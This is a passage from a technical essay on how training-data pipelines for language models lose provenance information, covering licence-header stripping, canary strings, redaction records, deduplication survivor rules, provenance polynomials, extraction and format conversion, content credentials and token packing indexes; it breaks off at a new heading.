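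Computer code loses even more information about its origin this way. *OpenCoder* (2024) found copyright notices at the start of over 15% of code files and removed them as repetitive, irrelevant to coding and possibly harmful to the model's performance. The code-cleaning steps in *Steel-LLM* (2025) remove copyright notices, email addresses and links, three of the main clues to where a file came from. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), a study of insecure training code, stripped every comment from its Python examples, including any licence headers written as comments.

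Stripping a header does little damage if the developer has the same information elsewhere. *Common Corpus* (2025) supplies its code with a direct link to the original on GitHub. The pipeline in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Approach to Extracting Algorithmic Logic from Neural Networks* (2025) deliberately leaves out original headers and comments, but keeps a machine-readable ledger of each item's licence, origin, commit and hash. A commit identifies one version of a repository (a project's collection of files), so a developer can still use the ledger to find the deleted header after the owner changes the file, as long as the repository exists.

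However, a link to the repository is sometimes a poor substitute for the copyright notice. *OpenCoder* gives "Copyright Intel Corporation (C) 2014-2016" as an example of a notice it removes. If a hobbyist has copied an Intel file into their own project, the link identifies the hobbyist but not Intel. Licence records kept for whole repositories have the same weakness, and some are guesses. For *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), developers took each repository's licence from a public archive of GitHub activity, and where the archive listed none, they used a program that picks the most likely licence. This is gap filling again, and a careful record would mark which licences the owner declared and which the program inferred.

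The order of the steps matters too. *EngGPT2* (2026) started from datasets that others had already cleaned, then used pattern matching to give each document a copyright risk score. If such a filter looks for phrases like "all rights reserved", it will miss a document whose notice an earlier cleaner deleted, even though the document is still just as protected by copyright. *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (2024) lists that phrase as *Wall Street Journal* boilerplate, so a cleaner that removes boilerplate may delete the words the filter needs. A developer can avoid the problem by running the copyright check before cleaning and storing its result.

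Keeping the uncleaned text is the most complete solution, and it has proved practical for books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, includes both the scanned text and a cleaned version. Cleaning removed less than 1% of the characters, including some page numbers and running heads, but the collection's makers considered the process partly destructive and did not want the cleaned version to replace the original. They also marked the origin of each field with a suffix on its name: `_src` for information from the collection, `_gen` for values they generated and `_ext` for information from outside. Unlike FlightFinder's users, users of this collection can tell from a field's name alone that its value was generated.

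### Markers that ask developers not to train

Some tests for AI models include a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that marks a document as unsuitable for training. *BetterBench* (2024) recommends putting one in every public file of test questions. Model developers can then filter out these files, and test creators can look for signs that a model was trained on them.

A cleaning program can remove a canary as noise. If a pipeline removes comments first and filters on canaries afterwards, it will keep a test file whose canary was in a comment. Canaries can survive text extraction from web pages, however. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on using canaries to trace AI agents to their owners, tested how well the strings survive ordinary web processing. Among the eight best of thirty visible canaries, nearly all survived conventional tools, and more than 60% survived when a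 language model extracted the text. A filter that removed anything shaped like an identifier reduced survival, but it also lowered the share of security puzzles that the agents solved from 46% to 27%.

A canary also protects only copies that contain it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports filtering on canaries, exact matches, and overlap with test questions. But rephrased questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, remained in the training data, as did official solutions and answers written by models. Some documents passed the filters because of formatting differences.

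Google removes text containing test questions from the training data for its Gemini models instead of filtering on canaries, according to the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is stronger because it works whether or not a canary is present. This is a good argument against relying on canaries alone, and the commenter would use both methods. A canary left in the data can also help outsiders detect that a model was trained on test documents. Several models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, can reproduce the canary from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests, which suggests that their training data included documents containing it. The worst outcome is for a cleaner to delete the string but keep the document, because the model then trains on the test and outsiders lose a way to find out.

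### Deleting personal data while keeping the record

However, much of this deletion is arguably the purpose of cleansing. Removing a telephone number to protect its owner achieves little if the audit trail still contains the number. The clinical trial database described earlier had this fault, since patients' full dates of birth were in both the database and its trail. Such data must be an exception to the rule that an audit trail should preserve every original value.

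An audit trail can record that a redaction happened without recording what it removed. An entry might give the document's identifier, the position in the text, the kind of data, the version of the redaction rule and the time. An auditor could use these entries to count redactions and to find every document that a faulty version of the rule had processed. But the auditor couldn't check whether a particular deletion was correct, for instance whether a "telephone number" was really a product code, because that would require the deleted value. The developer can partly make up for this by testing the rule on invented examples, or by having someone review a sample before the originals are deleted.

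Storing a hash in place of a deleted value does not protect the value if it is short. A computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in minutes and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this only while the key stays secret.

Records of redaction in published corpora are often much coarser. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that its developers removed usernames from GitHub issues and Stack Exchange posts, only email addresses from arXiv papers, and nothing from Wikipedia. This list doesn't show what they deleted from any one post. Redaction can also conflict with attribution. Stack Exchange publishes its users' posts under a licence that requires credit to the author, but the redaction removes the name to credit.

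Keeping a link to the original page would preserve the credit, but it might undo the redaction. A GitHub address contains the account name of the repository's owner, and the page may still display everything the developer removed. The developer can keep the addresses out of the training text and store them in a separate table that few people can read. If someone has a right to complete deletion, the developer must delete the address too. The table could still keep the item's number, the website it came from, and the date and reason for the deletion. The developer could no longer find the page, but could still show that it had handled the request.

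## Deduplication and the loss of alternative origins

Cleansing can corrupt an item's contents while leaving its address correct. Deduplication can make the record misleading even when the text and address are both genuine, because the crawler may have found the same text in forty other places and the pipeline has deleted every record of them. Developers deduplicate because crawlers fetch the same pages repeatedly, sites copy from one another, and a model gains little from training on a document more than a few times. How much the record loses depends on what the program counts as a duplicate and whether it logs what it removes.

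### Identical texts

Exact deduplication computes a hash of every text and keeps one item for each distinct hash. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for the Olmo 3 models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published their training data and code. Filtering had left 38.7 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl. Exact deduplication removed repeats within each snapshot and then across all of them, which left 12.8 billion documents.

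Exact deduplication removed 25.9 billion items but kept a copy of every distinct text. The removed items differed from the kept copies only in where and when a crawler had found them, so for an auditor, exact deduplication removes only provenance.

Whether two texts count as identical depends on what the program hashes. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for Chinese web text, unifies variant forms of characters, folds spaces and line breaks, and strips invisible characters before hashing, so pages that differ only in these respects share a hash. For *RefinedGAW*, a corpus built from 26 crawls of German academic websites, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) hash the extracted text unchanged, so texts that differ by a single space count as different. They deduplicate PDFs twice. Hashing the files reduced 84.9 million captures to 15.0 million different files, and hashing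 the extracted text removed another 2.4 million, because files with different bytes can contain the same text.

### Similar texts

Copies on different sites usually differ in a header, a date or a footer, and their hashes have nothing in common. To find them, a program cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words, and compares the two sets. The Jaccard similarity of sets *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either:

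J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "The museum opens at nine every day except Monday" and a copy with "ten" in place of "nine" each have seven three-word shingles. The changed word falls in three of them, so the sentences share four of ten distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.4. In a 500-word page with no repeated phrases, the same change would leave 495 of 501 shingles shared, a similarity of 0.99. Near-duplicate detection is therefore much more likely to miss short texts than long ones.

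MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing whole sets. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The two sentences' smallest numbers match when the lowest-numbered of their ten shingles appears in both. Each of the ten is equally likely to be lowest and four are shared, so the chance of a match is 4 in 10, which is the Jaccard similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, uses 64 hash functions and estimates the similarity as the share of them that produce a match. For a Jaccard similarity J, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/64), or about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

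Billions of texts are still too many to compare in pairs. The usual shortcut splits the numbers for each text into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity *s* passes with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Idahl and colleagues used 14 bands of eight to look for overlap between their corpus and others. With these settings, a pair has a 21% chance of becoming a candidate at a similarity of 0.6, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. The chance of selection therefore rises gradually around a "threshold of 0.8", and many pairs near it are selected or missed by chance. When they set aside texts that were identical after normalisation and checked samples of the other candidates, only 19% to 67% reached 0.8, depending on the datasets. The Olmo 3 and SomaliWeb pipelines calculate the similarity of each candidate pair before removing anything. This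 eliminates false matches but can't recover pairs that never shared a band.

Finally, the program joins matching pairs into groups and keeps one text from each group. For Olmo 3, this reduced 12.8 billion documents to 9.8 billion. This step loses the words that differed between copies as well as the occurrence records. Those words are often the byline, the date or the licence notice.

### Passages inside documents

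A paragraph can also recur in pages that are otherwise different. The last deduplication step for Olmo 3 used a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, to find strings of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. It removed repeats, along with short unique fragments between them. This cut 14% of the bytes but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents in the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues write that at least one occurrence of each repeated string remains, but their appendix describes removing all occurrences in some cases, so an auditor would need to check the code.

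The amount of text removed varies with the method. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares three ways of removing repeated passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, after document-level deduplication. The three methods removed between 7% and 21% of the remaining tokens.

Suppose a magazine interviews the author from the earlier example and prints three paragraphs of her essay. Passage removal may delete them from her own page and keep them in the interview. Both pages still have a correct address in the record, but anyone who traces the three paragraphs will find the magazine as their source. Preventing this requires recording, for each deletion, the document, the start and end positions, and the location of the surviving copy.

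Alternatively, the program can keep the repeated passages and label them. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for scanned books that groups similar paragraphs and tags each one with its group. Users can then remove the repeats themselves or look up where else a paragraph appears.

### Five captures of one essay

Suppose a crawler has captured the whole essay five times on three sites: the author's own, the magazine that reprinted it, and an aggregator that copies articles without permission and labels every page as free to use with credit. The extracted text is identical each time.

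| Capture | Site | Stated terms | Captured | Place in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magazine | All rights reserved | 3 February 2020 | Fourth |
| 2 | Author's site | Non-commercial use only | 9 June 2021 | First |
| 3 | Aggregator | Any use with credit | 17 September 2021 | Third |
| 4 | Author's site | Non-commercial use only | 5 March 2023 | Fifth |
| 5 | Aggregator | Any use with credit | 30 October 2024 | Second |

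The corpus will contain the same words whichever capture survives, but the recorded origin depends on the survivor rule:

| Survivor rule | Survivor | Recorded origin | Recorded terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest capture | 1 | Magazine | All rights reserved |
| First in the input | 2 | Author's site | Non-commercial use only |
| Most recent capture | 5 | Aggregator | Any use with credit |

If a company then removes every document whose record does not clear it for commercial use, it removes the essay under the first two rules but keeps it under the third, because of a label that the aggregator had no right to apply. Filtering before deduplication doesn't help, because the filter would drop captures 1, 2 and 4, and deduplication would then keep one of the aggregator's copies, leaving no record of the two sites that had reserved their rights. A program has to compare the terms across the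 whole group before it deletes anything in order to detect the conflict.

The rule also affects what happens if the author asks the developer to remove everything from her site. If deduplication kept capture 5, a search for her domain finds nothing and the essay stays. If it kept capture 2, the developer deletes the essay, even if the developer has a licence from the magazine that covers it.

### Which copy real pipelines keep

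Actual rules are often harder to interpret than these. The near-duplicate step for Olmo 3 keeps the document with the most recent crawl date. But the exact-duplicate step before it keeps an arbitrary copy of each text, so most of the dates are already gone. If a crawler found a text in 2015 and again in 2024, and the exact-duplicate step happened to keep the 2015 capture, the near-duplicate step would keep a near-copy from 2020 as the most recent. Gan and colleagues keep the "earliest" of several exact copies, meaning the first in the order of the input files. They work within a single crawl snapshot, and the order doesn't show which page is older.

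*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, and *SomaliWeb v1* instead keep the longest copy in each group of duplicates. This rule seems slightly better for provenance because a byline or licence notice makes a copy longer, although leftover menus do too.

For code, *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured what happens when the rule ignores dates. Chopra ran a deduplication script from BigCode, the project behind The Stack, on every version of every file in 306 repositories. The script keeps whichever member of a group comes first, and Chopra sorted the input by hash, so the choice was effectively random in time. In a typical repository, the current version survived for only 52% of files, and in a set of ten older projects the figure was 40%. Keeping the newest member raised both figures to 94% and added very little data. Chopra is concerned that models will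 learn outdated code, but licence information can also be lost. If a project changed its licence between two versions, the surviving version may carry the old terms.

The program that produced The Stack v2 ranks copies by licence first, then by two measures of popularity and by date. A rule that preferred permissive terms would pick the aggregator's copy of the essay. Under such a rule, one person who mislabels a copy could change the recorded terms of a text that many others had labelled correctly.

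Some pipelines deduplicate by web address instead of by text. The search version of *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of articles from state media, keeps only the latest capture of each address, which reduces 118 million articles to 58 million. This loses the earlier wordings of pages that changed, whereas deduplicating by text loses the other addresses of copied pages.

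### Storing the text once and every occurrence

The 785.8 million web texts extracted for RefinedGAW contained 111.3 million distinct texts. Keeping only one origin for each would have discarded the records of about 674 million occurrences. Idahl and colleagues store each distinct text once, under an identifier derived from its content, with a summary of its addresses, capture times, crawls and number of captures. They also link it to different texts that the same address served at other times. For the essay, the entry would hold one text, three addresses and five captures between February 2020 and October 2024.

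Exact deduplication does not require losing alternative origins. To keep them, the program only has to add the address of each repeat to a list instead of discarding the address, which leaves the corpus just as free of exact repeats.

A summary holds less information than a full log. If it lists addresses and times separately, a user may be unable to tell which site had the essay in 2021. The user needs that pairing to work out which terms applied when the terms have changed over the years. Idahl and colleagues also leave near-duplicates in place, so a copy with a different footer has its own entry, and they deduplicate web pages and PDFs separately. An author looking for her text may therefore have to gather several entries.

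The extra addresses are useful because pages disappear. The public release of RefinedGAW contains the index but no text, since it is unclear under European law whether the developers may redistribute it. Users fetch the pages themselves with a program that tries the alternative addresses if the main one fails. In August 2026 Idahl and colleagues tested this program on 10,000 web records. They could still download 36% of the pages, weighted to represent the whole index, and only 5% gave exactly the archived text. Availability was 19% for pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75% for pages from June 2025. An auditor will therefore usually fail to confirm an old origin on the live web, but has a better chance with three addresses than with one.

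Several other pipelines keep some but not all information about duplicates. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, remove near-duplicates only within each crawl, so a text that appears in six crawls can have six records. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, keeps one document from each group and gives it a weight based on the group's size, so that developers can train on widely copied texts more often. The weight shows that other copies existed but not where they were. The collection's software can also keep every document and only label the groups, which preserves all the addresses.

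The Olmo 3 developers discard the duplicate counts and later repeat a document up to seven times if a classifier rates it highly. Those repeats all come from the one copy kept after deduplication, which has one recorded origin, so how often a document occurs in the final mix doesn't show how often it occurred on the web.

### Working out what a withdrawal removes

A developer who has a record of all five occurrences can work out whether the essay would still be in the corpus without the author's site. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced provenance polynomials to answer questions like this. The expression *a·s + a·m* for the BayTours row is an example, in which multiplication represents records used together and addition represents alternatives.

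Identical copies add, because any one of them puts the text in the corpus. Let *m* stand for the magazine, *w* for the author's website and *g* for the aggregator. The essay's polynomial is

m + w + g + w + g = m + 2w + 2g

and the coefficients count the captures from each site. Exponents count repeated use within one derivation. In an example from lecture slides by Gatterbauer, in *Principles of scalable data management*, an output with the polynomial *2r² + rs* has three derivations, of which two use *r* twice and one uses *r* and *s* once each.

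To withdraw the author's site, the developer sets *w* to 0. The polynomial becomes *m + 2g*, so the essay stays in the corpus, supported by three captures. It is removed only when all three variables are 0. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) proves that, under a definition that counts every derivation, setting the withdrawn items to 0 gives the same polynomial as running the query again without them. A developer who has the polynomials can therefore work out what a withdrawal removes from the whole corpus without processing it again. The need to track trust and deletions in a data-sharing system called Orchestra originally motivated the method, according to *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011).

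Substituting different values into the same expression answers other questions. Setting every variable to 1 gives 5, the number of captures. Setting the variables to 1 for sites with acceptable terms and 0 for the rest shows whether any acceptable source supports the text.

Products matter when a training item combines sources. If a developer pairs the essay with a translation from a fourth site *t*, the pair has the polynomial

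(m + 2w + 2g)·t = mt + 2wt + 2gt

Without the author's site the pair survives, but without the translator's site every term is 0 and the pair has to go.

People have to decide which variables to set to 0. If the author withdraws her website, they set *w* to 0. If she withdraws the essay and owns the rights to it, the aggregator's copies have to be removed as well, and whether the magazine's must be removed may depend on her contract with the magazine. The calculation shows whether the pipeline would still produce the text, not whether the developer may keep it.

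The variables also have to stand for separate sources. Common kinds of duplicate in *Wieszcz-XIX* included three Google uploads of the same scan and single newspaper issues catalogued under several library identifiers. The three uploads would give three terms that look like independent support, but all three would become 0 if the library that owns the scanned book withdrew it.

### Why near-copies make the answer less certain

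Addition works for exact copies because it makes no difference which one survives. Suppose instead that the magazine shortened the essay's ending, and the program grouped the two versions and kept the author's. When she withdraws her site, the magazine's page is still an origin, but only for the shortened version. The developer would have to replace the author's text with the magazine's, which is possible only if it kept the magazine's version. If it kept the author's wording and changed the address to the magazine's, the record would point to a page that never contained that ending.

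Withdrawing a source can change the groups and even add a document to the corpus. Suppose texts A and B have a similarity of 0.82, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.68. A pipeline that joins linked pairs at a threshold of 0.8 puts all three in one group, as S-204 joined the other two customer records, and keeps one text. If B's source withdraws, nothing links A and C, and a fresh run would keep both A and C. A sum of copies can't represent this addition, because setting a variable to 0 only removes terms.

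Even a careful rerun may produce different duplicate groups if the software differs. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) compares two deduplication programs on an Armenian corpus of 5.82 million documents, using the same band settings but different shingles. One program marked 22.4% of the documents for removal and the other 23.5%, a difference of about 60,000 documents.

A group of duplicates can also be incomplete. To make the job manageable, the Olmo 3 developers split their documents into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates within each part, so near-copies in different parts both survive. In Wieszcz-XIX, a clean transcription of one edition and a machine-read scan of another in older spelling share so few exact words that MinHash can't match them. In a further test after deduplication, about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents had at least half their content in the training documents.

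Chopra found the same difficulty with code that developers want to keep out of training. SWE-bench tests models on real bug fixes, and a typical fix appears in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Deleting the fixed file by its hash removes only one version. Near-duplicate removal deletes more, but the version it keeps from each group may well contain the fix. Chopra proposes searching separately through every version that reaches the corpus. A developer who has promised to remove a withdrawn text should likewise search for it again, using the recorded groups only as a starting point.

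### The first capture and the first author

People may assume that the oldest occurrence in a complete list is the source. In the example, that would be the magazine, since the crawler reached it in February 2020 and the author's site only the following year. Idahl and colleagues give the same warning about RefinedGAW, where "first observed" means first in the archive. A single crawl in their series covers roughly half of the crawlable German academic web, so a page may be online for years before it appears in the archive. In the June 2025 crawl, 40.5% of the tokens from web pages were in texts new to the archive, but some of those texts may have been old.

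Labels can mislead in the same way. *Institutional Books* names each group of similar paragraphs after the member whose volume comes first alphabetically, which is unrelated to who wrote the text. Gan and colleagues store a publication date taken from each document's page, which is more informative. But a reprint normally carries its own date, and a site can put any date on a page.

The earliest capture shows that the text existed by that day. If the aggregator claimed to have commissioned the essay in 2021, the magazine's 2020 capture would disprove it. The captures can't settle whether the author or the magazine came first, so someone would have to look at the contract or the manuscript.

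## Format conversion from pages, files and images to model input

A crawler stores a web page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, but a language model trains on rows of integers. Programs change the form of the content several times in between, and an identifier that worked for the old form may not work for the new one. Nearly all of these programs could pass an identifier on, but whether they do depends on which fields the developer chose to include in the output.

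### One page from capture to batch

Suppose the pipeline has kept the crawler's visit to the author's own site on 5 March 2023.

| Form | Identifiers a program can carry on | What it drops or makes meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| WARC capture | Web address, capture time, record ID, hash of the page | Nothing yet |
| Extracted text | Address, time and record ID | Hash of the page, positions in the HTML, the server's headers |
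| JSON record | The same, as named fields beside the text | Any field the developer leaves out |
| Tokens | File path and document ID, in a separate file | Positions counted in characters |
| Packed sequences | Start and end of each document, in an index | The document as a unit, because one sequence can hold parts of several |
| Shuffled batch | Each sequence's old number, in an index | The order of the sequences |

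The crawler gives each capture a unique code, the record ID. This identifies a capture better than the address, which can have several captures (the crawler had also visited the author's site in 2021). Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) matched pages by record ID and capture date when they compared three versions of a web corpus in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, because the same page had different text in each version.

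JSON is a text format that stores each value under a name, so adding a record ID takes only one short field, but many corpora leave it out. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), which describes a corpus of 23.6 billion labelled web documents, notes that earlier collections often kept just the address and a handful of quality scores. With only an address, an auditor can visit the page as it is today but can't tell which capture the text came from.

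### Why the hash of a page does not match its text

A program computes a hash from bytes, and files can hold the same word as different bytes. Take a page that contains only the word "café" in a paragraph:

| Stored form | Bytes, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| The page, `<p>café</p>`, in the older Latin-1 encoding | 3C 70 3E 63 61 66 E9 3C 2F 70 3E |
| The extracted word, still in Latin-1 | 63 61 66 E9 |
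| The same word in UTF-8, the usual encoding today | 63 61 66 C3 A9 |
| The same, with a line break at the end | 63 61 66 C3 A9 0A |

A reader sees "café" in all four forms, but each has a different hash. Extraction removed seven bytes of markup, re-encoding replaced the single byte for "é" with two, and a text editor might add the line break without anyone noticing.

An auditor who compares the hash of the extracted text with the hash of the page will get a mismatch whether the extraction was honest or someone substituted another text. Normalising spaces and encodings before hashing prevents mismatches caused by those differences, but not those caused by extraction. Storing both hashes in one entry, along with the name of the program that extracted the text, lets the auditor check that the page is the right one, run the program again, and check the result against the stored hash of the text.

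### Two extractors, two texts

That check works only if the auditor has the same extractor, because extractors differ in what they keep as content. jusText divides a page into blocks and classifies each by features such as length, share of links and number of common words. Resiliparse applies simple rules to the HTML and is designed for speed. Trafilatura is designed to keep more kinds of content, including lists and tables.

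Li and colleagues ran jusText, Resiliparse and Trafilatura on the same Common Crawl captures. One page, from a Pokémon fan encyclopedia, has a large table of a creature's moves. jusText removed the table. Resiliparse kept it but ran some columns together, so that a power of 80 came out as "08080". Trafilatura kept the column headings but lost the contents.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages end up in the corpus. In one experiment, Li and colleagues extracted text from the captures with three different tools, then applied the same filters and deduplication to each version. The captures yielded 193 billion tokens with resiliparse, 135 billion with trafilatura and 124 billion with jusText. Only 39% of the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one. Filters run on the extracted text, so a page can fail because of how it was extracted. An auditor who replays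 the pipeline with a different extractor from the developer's may therefore fail to find a document that the developer used.

Repeating an extraction therefore requires the extractor's version and settings as well as its name. Li and colleagues report using resiliparse 0.14.5, trafilatura 2.0.0 and jusText 3.0.2, with resiliparse's main-content option turned on and the other two at their defaults. They chose that version of resiliparse to match an earlier corpus and warn that newer releases may behave differently. Trafilatura can also fall back on other extractors, including jusText, so their versions matter too. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that learns separate settings for each publisher. A developer who used it would have to keep the settings for the author's site on the day of extraction.

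### Infini-News and the choice of fields

In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed 180 terabytes of WARC files from Common Crawl's news archive, which begins in August 2016, into a searchable corpus of 1.36 billion articles. They ran trafilatura on each page and kept the cleaned text, title, date, URL, and labels for language and country. This reduced storage about a hundredfold.

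The conversion lost less provenance than one might expect. The corpus identifies articles by their original WARC record IDs, so each can still be traced to its capture. A separate field stores the author's name, which trafilatura found for 75% of articles. Lazzaroni and colleagues also left duplicates in, so a story that forty newspapers copied still has forty addresses. They do not redistribute the HTML, but Common Crawl still offers it, so anyone can extract an article again. The paper doesn't give the version of trafilatura, so anyone who wants to reproduce the same text has to look for the version in the project's public code.

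The country labels are harder to check. For 11,316 of the 59,885 web domains that have one, the main evidence was in the HTML or on the publisher's contact pages, in places such as copyright footers and addresses written for search engines. Extraction removes most of this evidence from the corpus, so a user who doubts a label has to go back to the WARC files. On a test of 225 sites, 88.8% of the labels were correct. But one rule, which relied on the tax number in a site's legal notice, was right only a quarter of the time, partly because some Polish news organisations are registered for tax in Belgium.

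The number of articles recovered depends on the extractor. Infini-News and another news extractor, fundus, processed the same 48 hours of archive files for the same publishers. For nine search terms, Infini-News typically returned about 30% more articles, mostly because fundus has stricter filters. For example, Infini-News found 960 articles mentioning Macron, and fundus found 654.

### PDFs

A PDF is harder to convert than a web page because it records the position of each character but often not the reading order. In an article with two columns, a program that reads straight across the page will join the first line of the left column to the first line of the right. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of pages, in which case a program has to recognise the letters (optical character recognition, or OCR). Two programs can produce different words, as well as different spacing, from the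 same PDF.

According to olmOCR's *Viewing results*, the conversion tool writes a record for each PDF that includes the path of the original file, the version of olmOCR, and the range of output characters that came from each page. An auditor can use the path and ranges to find and check the page a sentence came from. Later edits to the text can make the ranges wrong, though. For example, if a cleaning program deletes a 40-character header from page 1, the ranges for all later pages will be off by 40 characters unless the program corrects them.

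The document's ID is a hash of the output text. It is useful for finding duplicates, but it doesn't match the hash of the PDF, and it changes if a new version of the tool recognises one letter differently. The file path links the text back to the PDF, but it may point to a folder on the developer's own storage that an outsider can't open. The developer would have to record the file's original web address separately.

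olmOCR uses an AI model to read the pages and switches to a conventional program when the model fails. The record gives the number of pages on which this happened. If it happened on two pages out of forty, that number alone does not show which two, so an auditor who finds garbled text can't tell which program produced it.

### Signed images

Some images carry signed records of their origin, called content credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains C2PA, a standard for attaching these records to images and other files. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a camera or editing program writes a manifest with statements about who made the image, when and how, and which earlier images went into it. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate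 ties the key to its owner. C2PA uses existing standards for this, including X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity (C2PA, 2025).

To prevent someone from attaching a signed manifest to a different picture, the standard binds the manifest to its image in one of two ways. A hard binding is a hash of the image data. If the hash matches, the image is exactly the one the signer described, and any change to the data breaks the match. A soft binding is either a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks or an invisible watermark in the pixels. It can identify an image after changes that break the hash, but it is weaker evidence because two similar pictures may have similar fingerprints.

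| What happens to the image | Hard binding | Soft binding |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file exactly | Matches | Matches |
| A website strips the manifest | Nothing left to compare with, unless someone kept a copy | Can lead to a copy of the manifest in a registry |
| Someone crops or resizes it | Fails | Often still matches, less reliably the more of the picture is gone |
| A program decodes it into a tensor | Fails once the program resizes or rescales the pixels, and the manifest stays behind in the file | May still match if someone turns the tensor back into a picture |

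A tensor is the grid of numbers that an image model takes as input. Preparing one usually involves shrinking the picture. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, for example, leaves one pixel for about every 239 in the original. Many different photographs could give the same result, so nobody can recover the original from the tensor or check the camera's signature against it. Balan and colleagues include this conversion in a stage that, they find, current pipelines do not make fully verifiable.

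Editing software that supports C2PA can sign a cropped image again and name the original as its source. This preserves the record of origin, but people have to trust the software, and an attacker who controlled it could sign anything. Cryptographic proofs that an image results from a permitted edit would reduce the need for that trust.

The simplest precaution for a training pipeline is to check the hard binding before decoding anything, and to store the result and the manifest under the image's ID. The order also matters for consent, because a manifest can state whether the creator permits AI training, and a program that decodes first will no longer have that statement when it filters.

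### Tokens and the files that index them

Tokenisation turns text into numbers. Programs usually join the tokens of many documents into one long array, with a special token to mark the end of each document. Most tokenisers let a developer turn the tokens back into text, but the array has no field for the address each document came from.

Dolma, a toolkit for preparing training text, shuffles documents at this point. Each process opens several input files, takes some documents from each, mixes them and writes the result, so a document's position in the input no longer indicates its position in the array. Documents can still be traced because Dolma writes a second file with one line per document, giving the document's ID, its start and end in the array, and the path of the original file. If the essay occupies tokens 81,200 to 83,650, its line links that range to the JSON record, which links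 to the capture.

If that second file goes missing, only the document boundaries can be recovered. OLMo-core's *data.utils* describes a function that searches the array for end-of-document tokens and writes a new list of where each document starts and ends. The new list shows that a document runs from token 81,200 to 83,650, but not which document it is. The function's source code names the new list after the token file, with the ending ".csv.gz". Dolma's file has the same ending, so a developer should check that running the function doesn't overwrite Dolma's fuller file.

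Some software never stores the origin in the index. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, which documents part of its training library Megatron Core, describes an index that holds the length and position of each sequence and the range of sequences in each document. The index identifies documents only by number, so the developer has to keep a separate table that links those numbers to the sources.

### Packing and shuffling

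NVIDIA's documentation gives an example of packing documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The program first puts the documents in random order, and this one begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8 (document 8 comes up repeatedly because the program goes through the data three times). It then joins the documents, cuts them into sequences and shuffles those as well. The first five come out like this:

| Sequence | Contents | Place in training order |
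|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 1,024 tokens of document 8 | Second |
| 1 | Last 512 tokens of document 8, then its first 512 again | Fifth |
| 2 | Last 1,024 tokens of document 8 | Third |
| 3 | All of documents 9, 6 and 7, then the first 300 tokens of document 5 | Tenth |
| 4 | Last 1,000 tokens of document 5, then the first 24 of document 8 | First |

The model trains on the end of document 5 first and on its beginning nine sequences later, so there is no single step at which it trained on document 5. Sequence 3 also can't be traced to one document, because it contains text from four.

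Three lists link each training sequence to its source documents. The first gives the order of the documents, the second gives the document and token at which each sequence starts, and the third gives the shuffled order of the sequences. To find what the model trained on first, an auditor looks up the first entry in the third list, which in this example is sequence 4. The second list shows that sequence 4 starts 300 tokens into the sixth document drawn and ends 24 tokens into the seventh, which are documents 5 and 8 in the first list. The program can rebuild all three lists from the token files, the settings and the random seed.

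The lists are correct only for the token files they were made from. If someone deletes a document and regenerates the files under the same names, the old lists will point to the wrong tokens without raising an error. Code in MindSpore, another machine-learning framework, guards against this by including a fingerprint of the corpus in the names of the lists. Because the program computes the fingerprint from the documents' lengths alone, it can detect a shift in position but not the replacement of one document by another of the same length.

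A document can also be in the corpus without the model training on it. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* describes an alternative packing method that avoids splitting documents but can discard the end of any that are too long. MaxText, a training library that can read the same files, drops the tokens left over at the end of each file. By default it also ignores sequences with heavy repetition when it calculates updates to the model, according to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*. A run may also stop early. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, prepared about 450 billion tokens for their model and trained it on 400 billion, so about a ninth went unused. In all these cases, an index of the corpus would have shown the author that her essay was there, but she would have needed the packing and shuffling lists and a log of the run to find out whether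 the model trained on it.

### Rebuilding the order of training

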